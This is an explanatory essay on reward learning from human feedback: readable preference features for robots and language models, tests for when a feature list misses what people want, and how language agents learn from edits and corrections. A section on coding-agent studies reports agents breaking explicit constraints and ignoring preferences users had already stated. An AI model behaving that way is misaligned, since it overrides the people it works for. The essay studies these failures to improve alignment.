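| Missing feature | Random movement | Reward learned from raw positions | Features proposed all at once | ALGAE |
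|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the laptop | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Height above the table | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Angle of the cup | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Distance from the person | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

The reward learned from raw positions was hardly better than choosing movements at random, so the named features helped the robot generalise. Comparing the two movements helped most with the laptop and very little with the distance from the person. When GPT-4o proposed everything at once, it tended to include many irrelevant features.

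ALGAE doesn't detect the misfit by itself in these experiments. To determine whether to continue, the software compared the robot's movement with the demonstration on the true features, which only the researchers knew. Peng and colleagues suggest that in a real home a person would judge whether the robot was doing the right thing. Without a stopping rule, the process could continue indefinitely, because the instructions to GPT-4o request a new feature each time and don't include the option of answering that nothing is missing.

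### Readable features in preference data

The same approach can work for text, where the features might be "uses a numbered list" or "refuses the request". Developers can write the features by hand as a scoring rubric, have people or a language model score each answer on each item, and learn the weights from human choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) instead derives written principles from the choices and uses language models as annotators to evaluate those principles.

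In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) derive the set of features from the data. They convert both answers in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and subtract one from the other. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents this difference using 32 features, of which only about four are active for any pair. For each feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs in which it is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the answers. A second language model uses this description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the labels don't correlate significantly with its values. Finally, they use a logistic regression to estimate how each feature affects people's choices, holding the difference in length constant.

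As with the robot's traces, the features don't come from the choices. The autoencoder is trained on pairs of answers without labels for which one people preferred, so only the regression weights can adapt to fit those labels. With 32 weights, the chance of fitting random labels perfectly is 50% for 64 comparisons and far below one in a billion for 200.

Across seven datasets, the readable features predicted choices with an average AUC (the same measure as AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing) of 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a neural reward model with three billion parameters. Movva and colleagues calculate that the readable features achieve 67% of the neural model's improvement over guessing and 84% of the improvement possible with the embeddings. The 84% figure implies an AUC of roughly 0.705 for a simple model on the embeddings. About two thirds of the gap between the readable features and the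 neural model is therefore present before the features are made readable.

Their features also outperformed those from the earlier method for deriving principles. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports a similar pattern for six datasets, where 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal.

The list is useful because a developer can read it. On LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, an answer that refuses the request is 31 percentage points less likely to win. In HH-RLHF, an answer that goes along with a violent or illegal request is 14 points less likely to win. A developer who trains one reward model on both datasets would mix contradictory signals, and neither the training loss nor the scores would show this explicitly.

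### Measuring what the list lacks

A readable model beside a neural one provides a test that neither provides alone. Suppose engineers keep 1,000 comparisons out of training. The readable model predicts 66% of the choices and the neural model 72%. A month later, the same annotators judge the same pairs again and give the same answer 76% of the time. (All these numbers are invented.)

The 6-point gap between the models measures structure in the texts that the neural model captures and the readable model misses. Chance is unlikely to explain it. If the models disagree on 160 pairs, a 6-point gap means that the neural model is right on 110 of them and the readable model on 50. Two equally good models would each be right on about 80, with a standard deviation of 6.3, so 110 is nearly five standard deviations above the expected number.

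The engineers can read those 160 pairs. They might find that the neural model often gives a higher score to the answer with a worked example, and that the annotators often choose that answer too. "Gives a worked example" would then be a candidate for the list. The engineers would need new comparisons to test it, because they chose the feature by looking at these.

The list may also be complete but combined in the wrong way. A readable model that adds up its features can't represent that people like jokes in replies to casual questions but dislike them in replies to medical ones, even if "contains a joke" and "medical question" are both on the list. Training a more flexible model on the same named features would show whether this is the problem. If its accuracy rises to 72%, the engineers don't need a new feature, but they probably do if it stays near 66%.

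The 4-point gap between the neural model and the annotators' repeated answers has several possible causes. Some of it may be noise, since the model's 72% has a margin of error of nearly 3 points with 1,000 pairs. Annotators may also have remembered their first answers, which would inflate their 76%. They may have stable preferences that differ between people, which a model can't predict without knowing who is answering. Or both models may lack something that all the annotators care about. Other annotators' answers to the same pairs would help distinguish the last two explanations.

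The neural model's shortfall could be much larger than 4 points. As with agreement between annotators, a repeat rate of 76% puts the ceiling at 76% only if people are certain about some pairs and guess on the rest. If all the pairs are equally hard, the ceiling is about 86% and the shortfall is 14 points.

The robot's alarm can also work again with the readable model, because named features and a weight vector of fixed length give β a stable meaning. Suppose β has been about 1, and a new batch contains 200 comparisons in which the readable scores differ by 1 point. The model predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 146 times, but they choose it only 110 times. The best-fitting β for this batch is 0.2.

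As on the robot, this drop could mean careless answers or a missing feature, but here the engineers can also check the neural model. If the neural model predicts the new batch as well as before, the answers aren't careless, and the readable model lacks something the neural model has learned. If the neural model does worse too, while annotators still repeat their answers as often as usual, both models probably lack something, unless the labelling instructions have changed.

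This works only if the two models stay separate. The deep IRL network in the robot experiments received the known features in its last layer, alongside what it computed from the raw positions. A network built this way can account for anything the known features fail to explain, which hides their misfit.

### Blind spots in the list

The most serious objection to this strategy is that a list contains only what its author thought of, even when the author is a language model. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that ALGAE works only if the language model's assumptions agree with what the person wants. The filter in *Robots That Know What to Ask* has the same weakness. GPT-5.2 is instructed to judge a feature's relevance by what a typical human would expect, and to exclude the feature if its relevance is unclear. If someone with a severe allergy wants the cup kept away from the apple, the filter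 would probably remove the feature that matters most to her. The follow-up instead keeps such features in the model and only pulls their weights towards zero, so enough answers could still change them.

Learning the list from data avoids this reliance on common sense, but each feature still has to be measured. A language model could easily suggest "recommends books that exist". However, the 32 features come from embeddings, which Movva and colleagues consider unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct. Partly for this reason, they remove questions with objectively correct answers before the analysis. The invented books would therefore be hard to find with this method. An engineer who already suspects that some books are invented could look up every title in a library catalogue and add the result as a feature.

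A reward model, readable or neural, also can't learn whether people care about a feature if the two answers in each pair never differ in it. Movva and colleagues compare two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, whose annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. In PRISM, the answers came from 21 language models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. In Community Alignment, one language model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they discussed environmental issues. If no pair in a dataset differed in environmental content, the accuracy gap between the readable and neural models wouldn't reveal that both had failed to learn whether people care about it, because the held-out pairs wouldn't differ in it either.

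Annotators' own explanations could help find features missing from the list. Some annotators in Community Alignment wrote down why they preferred an answer, and the autoencoder never used these notes. A language model judged that 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one of the features active in that pair of answers, while 33.3% matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features. The other 40% would be a sensible place to look, although many may have failed to match only because they were brief or vague.

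### The neural model as a yardstick

Using the accuracy gap to judge the list assumes that the neural model is the better guide, but the gap can be wrong in both directions. For example, it doesn't reveal a feature that both the neural model and the list lack. Suppose that in 5% of comparisons the only important difference is whether the recommended books exist, and that people choose the answer with real books 90% of the time. If both models are at 50% on these pairs, each loses 2 points of overall accuracy and the gap between them stays at 6. Adding features until the gap closed would not help anyone find the missing one.

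The neural model can also be more accurate than the explicit features for a bad reason. If one of the language models that wrote the answers usually wins, the network might learn to recognise that model's style. This would improve accuracy on held-out pairs from the same source, just as the stand-ins did in Tien and colleagues' robot experiments. An engineer who added "sounds like that model" to the feature list would close part of the accuracy gap but make the readable reward worse.

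The engineer would at least see the words before adding them. A feature may predict people's choices and still be one that developers don't want to reward, as with the preference against refusals on LMArena. Movva and colleagues used this feature to find harmful examples and change their labels, which raised a safety score by 37% with no loss in general performance. Wang and colleagues had flipped labels that an ensemble disagreed with, without knowing why people had chosen as they did. Movva and colleagues could name the preference they were overruling, but overruling it was their own decision and did not follow from the data.

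## What can a language agent do with a correction it cannot explain?

A language agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, such as drafting an email or editing a program's files. People correct it by rewriting its draft, stopping it halfway, or telling it what is wrong, much as they correct a robot arm by pushing it.

### What a correction carries

A preference label records only which of two answers a person chose. An edit also shows which words the person objected to, what they wanted instead and how much they changed. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that a single edit supplies three kinds of training data. The edited text is an example to imitate, the original and edited texts form a comparison in which the edited one is preferred, and the amount of editing is a quantity to minimize. A developer who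 keeps only the comparison treats a one-word change and a complete rewrite the same.

When a user interrupts an agent, the timing is also evidence. If a user stops a coding agent while it is deleting a folder, the deletion is probably the reason. But people differ in how closely they watch. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes 400 sessions in which people used an agent on websites, and identifies four styles, from hands-off supervision to taking over completely. An interruption from someone who rarely steps in is probably stronger evidence of a problem than one from someone who steps in constantly.

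A spoken or typed correction often includes a reason. For example, "Don't blame the supplier, we need them next month" tells the agent about an aim it may not have considered and a fact it didn't know, neither of which a push can convey.

### The smallest edit with the same effect

Bobu and colleagues compared each push on the robot arm with the smallest push that would have changed the known features equally. An engineer could try the same comparison with edits. The method illustrated below has not been tested.

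Suppose an agent represents only two aspects of an email, its length and its formality. It drafts a complaint about a late delivery, and the user changes 40 words so that the email no longer blames the supplier. The edit also makes the email eight words shorter and slightly more formal. The user could have achieved the same length and formality by changing only 12 words, deleting one eight-word sentence and replacing four informal words. Length and formality don't account for the other 28 changed words, so the user probably had an aim that the agent doesn't represent.

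The smallest edit is hard to find. A push on the robot arm consists of seven numbers, but a 200-word email has far more possible edits than a computer could check. A language model could propose a small edit, but if its best attempt changes 20 words when 12 would do, the measured excess falls from 28 words to 20. The proposed edit could also be too small. Cutting the last eight words of a sentence might produce the right length but leave the sentence unfinished. No user would do that, so comparing the user's edit with it would exaggerate the excess.

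It is also unclear what scale to measure a correction on. Deleting a 60-word paragraph takes a second, while correcting one figure may take an hour of research. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) asked 30 people to rate how appropriate each summary was and then adapt it for children or for busy managers. The ratings had a correlation of −0.32 with the amount of editing, which therefore accounted for only about 10% of the variation in a person's ratings.

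Important edits can be tiny. If the user changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday", length and formality stay the same, so the smallest edit with the same effect on them is no edit at all. The known features explain none of the change, but the excess is only one word. Measuring the excess as a share of the edit would catch this case (100%, against 70% for the complaint), but it would also flag every corrected typing error.

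The Boltzmann formula is also a poor model of a careless person. At β = 0 it makes every possible edit equally likely. Nearly all possible edits replace most of the words, because each word could become any of thousands of others, so a random editor would rewrite almost everything. It may be better to skip β and measure directly how large the excess usually is when people have a known aim.

That requires labelled cases. Suppose people who want to change only length or formality leave an excess of 28 words or more in 10% of their edits, and people with another aim do so in 60% of theirs. An excess that large is then six times as likely when there is another aim. But if only one edit in ten has another aim, the odds that an edit with such an excess has one are still 6 to 9, a probability of 40%. Researchers could collect labelled cases by telling people what to aim for, as Gröner and Chiou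 did with their two audiences, but as with the robot, the results might not carry over to aims the researchers didn't think to include.

### Putting the preference into words

Researchers who study edits have mostly skipped the question of whether a known preference fits, and had a language model write down a new one. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, call their general framework PRELUDE and their algorithm CIPHER. In its main version, CIPHER does the following for each new document:

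1. It finds the five most similar earlier documents and merges the preferences stored with them into one description, such as "bullet points, brief".
2. It adds this description to the language model's instructions, and the model writes a draft.
3. The user edits the draft. If the edit is smaller than a threshold, CIPHER stores the description it has just used. Otherwise, the language model writes the preference that "best explains" the edit, and CIPHER stores that instead.

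In the experiments, GPT-4 played both the agent and the user. Over 200 rounds, the simulated user edited summaries or emails according to a hidden preference that depended on the kind of source document. The best version of CIPHER reduced total editing by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an agent that learned nothing.

CIPHER can't return "no preference fits", because its third step always produces a description. That description can be anything a language model can say about a user in a few words, so one will fit almost any edit. The threshold is also a problem, because if it were five tokens, changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" would count as approval of the draft.

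Less editing also doesn't show that the description is right. Gao and colleagues checked how often the description was closer to the user's true preference than to the preferences for other kinds of document. For emails, the version of CIPHER that needed the least editing passed this check 36% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Another version passed 49% of the time but needed about 50% more editing. These results varied a lot between runs, but they suggest that a description can reduce editing without identifying what the user wanted.

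Gröner and Chiou tested whether such gains hold with real people. They compared an agent that didn't learn with two simplified methods, one that showed the language model the last five edits and one that kept a running list of inferred preferences. When GPT-4o played the user, a single edit was enough for both methods to beat the agent that didn't learn. With people, showing past edits didn't significantly improve the summaries between the first and the last. The running list did (p = 0.003), but only eight people used it, and all of them seemed to have just cut sentences. Gröner and Chiou attributed this result to fatigue and low effort, and concluded that neither method had helped.

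One entry in the running list was that the user had "shortened the summary significantly". This was true, but it described the edit without explaining it or giving a target length, and later summaries didn't get shorter. GPT-4o was instructed to list preferences but wasn't told it could find that none fit.

Misra and colleagues train the language model itself on edits instead of storing descriptions. Their theory assumes that the model can learn the ideal way of responding and that a formula with a known β describes how people edit. Under these assumptions, an odd edit can only be noise, so the method has no way to report that its assumptions don't fit the edits.

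Their experiments show that edits can mislead even when nothing is missing. They simulated a "strong" user, who corrects everything that violates a preference, and a "weak" one, who acts on only some preferences each time, so leaving text unchanged doesn't mean they liked it. Imitating the strong user's edited summaries reduced later editing per word of the agent's text from 0.95 to 0.54, while imitating the weak user's reduced it only from 0.94 to 0.93. Treating the weak user's edits as comparisons lowered it to 0.83, and combining both kinds of training lowered it to 0.36.

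Two other systems come closer to reporting a misfit. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant for coordinating people by email. The assistant first uses a language model to check whether an edit concerns format or style. If it doesn't, as with the change from "Tuesday" to "Thursday", the model outputs that no learning is needed. But the model doesn't check whether a known preference explains the edit, so it wouldn't distinguish a new style preference from a known one.

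*Latent Preference Modeling for Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling* (2026) presents PREFINE, which infers preferences from a user's choices in earlier sessions. A verifier rejects hypotheses that have weak support or are too specific, and the system revises them. With few sessions, 39% of hypotheses passed initially and 84% passed after revision. With more sessions, about 74% passed initially and 95% after revision. No hypothesis passed in the remaining 5% to 16% of cases, and a developer could treat these as cases where no inferred preference fits the user's choices.

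| System | What happens to a correction | Can it report that no known preference fits? |
|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | A language model writes a preference that explains it | No |
| Running list of preferences | A language model adds to a list of style preferences | No |
| Fine-tuning on edits | The language model learns to imitate or prefer the edited text | No, the theory assumes that the ideal response can be learned |
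| DoubleAgents | A language model summarises it if it concerns format or style | Only that the edit is about something else |
| PREFINE | A verifier accepts or rejects the proposed preference | Partly, when every proposal fails |

### When the agent already knew

An agent may also need correcting because it ignored something it had been told. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. They used GPT-5.4 to find episodes where a developer objected to something the agent had done. A second pass removed almost half of the candidates because the conversation didn't support them, leaving 16,118 episodes.

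In 38% of these episodes the agent had broken an explicit constraint, about three quarters of the time because it failed to follow instructions. In 27% the agent had misread what the developer wanted. Just under half of these misreadings happened because the developer had left something important out of the request. For instance, a developer asked for pagination, wanting buttons for moving between pages, and got a page that scrolls forever.

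In about 28% of all episodes, the developer had already stated the preference and the agent didn't act on it. An agent should therefore check whether a correction repeats an earlier instruction before inferring a new preference. The percentages are approximate because causes are hard to judge. Two human experts agreed on the cause in 65% of a sample of episodes, and GPT-5.4 matched their final labels in 72%.

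The study also covers only objections that developers stated. If a developer fixes the code without commenting, the conversation doesn't record the correction. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) captures some of these silent corrections because its data record who wrote each line of the saved code. Before saving their work, developers deleted about 30% of the code that agents had written. These deletions show that developers didn't want the code, but they don't show why.

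Some evaluations now use the number of corrections an agent needs as a measure of its quality. *SWE-Together* (2026), a benchmark that replays real coding sessions with a simulated user, reports that better agents need far fewer corrections. But its simulated user can't interrupt the agent or edit files, so the benchmark leaves out the two kinds of feedback that most resemble a push.

### Discarding the correction or learning less from it

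The right response to an unexplained correction depends on the setting. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot should stop and ask if it is carrying something with a person, but might ignore the input if it is working on its own near the person.

Discarding a correction makes sense when it is probably careless. Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 of the 64 people who finished their study for rushing and another 16 for not changing the first summary. An agent that learned from people like these could learn that a poor draft was fine. But the researchers admit that leaving a summary unchanged could mean either that it was good or that the person made little effort, so some of the people they excluded may have been satisfied with the summary.

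Discarding corrections the agent can't explain mainly harms people with unusual needs. Suppose a blind user removes every table from an agent's summaries because their screen reader handles tables badly. If the agent represents only preferences about length and formality, these edits will always look like wasted effort, and an agent that discards them will keep producing tables. Filtering out preference labels that disagree with the majority carries the same risk.

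Keeping a record of unexplained corrections takes little effort and reduces this risk. Suppose careless editing removes the table from 5% of summaries. The chance of it removing the table from four or more of ten summaries is about 0.1%, so that many removals would give the agent good evidence of a real preference, even though no single edit would be convincing.

The robot learned less from a doubtful correction. That is harder when preferences are stored as sentences, because an instruction such as "never use tables" is either in the prompt or not. CIPHER instead limits the damage by using a stored preference only for similar documents. Gao and colleagues also tested a method without this restriction, which inferred a single preference from all past edits and applied it to every document. Compared with learning nothing, it led to 20% more editing for summaries but 14% less for emails.

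### Asking

An agent can ask the user for a reason that no analysis of the edit would find, but at present agents rarely ask. In the Claude Code sessions studied by Baumann and colleagues, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 4.5% and objected to its work in about 46%. These developers had chosen to share their sessions and were probably early adopters, but the difference between the rates of clarification requests and objections is large.

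Whether a question is worth asking depends on how often the alarm is right. In the complaint example, an excess of 28 words meant a 40% chance of an unrepresented aim. If a question takes the user 20 seconds and discovering the aim would save two minutes of later editing, asking saves 48 seconds of editing on average, which is more than the 20 it takes. If the chance were 10%, asking would save only 12 seconds of editing and wouldn't be worthwhile. The break-even chance is about 17%.

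When several agents share one person, each question an agent asks takes attention away from the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this situation mathematically. An agent that lacks information can either search for it or ask the person. If the agent has finished everything else it could do, the best policy uses two thresholds for the number of failed searches to determine when to search again and when to ask. A coding agent could likewise search the project's tests and past discussions for the reason for a correction before asking the developer.

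*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) scores agents on both kinds of error, asking too much and asking too little. Precision is the share of an agent's questions that are relevant, recall is the share of the missing information that those questions obtain, and the score is

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task lacks four pieces of information. An agent that asks five questions, three of them relevant, and obtains three of the pieces has a precision of 60%, a recall of 75% and a score of 67%. An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and obtains all four pieces has a recall of 100% but a precision of 8%, so its score is 15%.

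*CONTRA* (2026), a method for coding agents, improves precision by testing each question before asking it. The agent writes programs for the different possible answers, runs them, and keeps the question only if the programs behave differently. In tests with four coding agents, *CONTRA* had the highest F1 of the methods compared. An agent that writes emails could use the same check after an edit. It would list possible reasons for the edit, write the next email under each, and ask only if the emails differ. If the real reason isn't on the list, though, the emails might all look the same and the agent wouldn't ask. An open question such as "Why did you rewrite these two sentences?" avoids this problem but takes longer to answer.

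An agent can also benefit from knowing when a particular person is likely to step in. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* trained language models to predict this from people's interaction styles, which improved accuracy by 61% to 63% over models without this training. In a study, users rated agents that used these predictions 36.8% more useful. The models don't predict what the person wants, so they could help an agent decide when to ask a question but not what to ask.

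### Adding a preference

Unlike the robot, a language agent can add a new preference by writing a sentence, but it has to work out whether the sentence is true and where it applies. After the complaint, the agent might write "prefers polite emails", "never blames anyone" or "avoids blaming suppliers we still need". All three explain the edit, but they lead to different emails when the user next writes to a careless contractor.

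One safeguard is to let the user decide which inferred preferences the agent uses. *Designing with Cinematic Language* (2026) describes a video-editing tool that infers preferences from people's edits and from the changes they undo, then lets them confirm or dismiss each preference before it is used in a new task. This should stop many wrong preferences, but users can only judge the ones the tool has inferred. If the right one isn't among them, dismissing every suggestion won't show what is missing.

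The agent could also test the new sentence on past edits by adding it to its instructions, redrafting earlier emails to suppliers, and comparing the results with the versions the user finally sent. If the average difference fell from 40 words to 15 on emails the agent had not used to infer the sentence, that would be good evidence for keeping it. If the sentence makes redrafted emails to other people differ more from what the user sent, it should apply only to suppliers.
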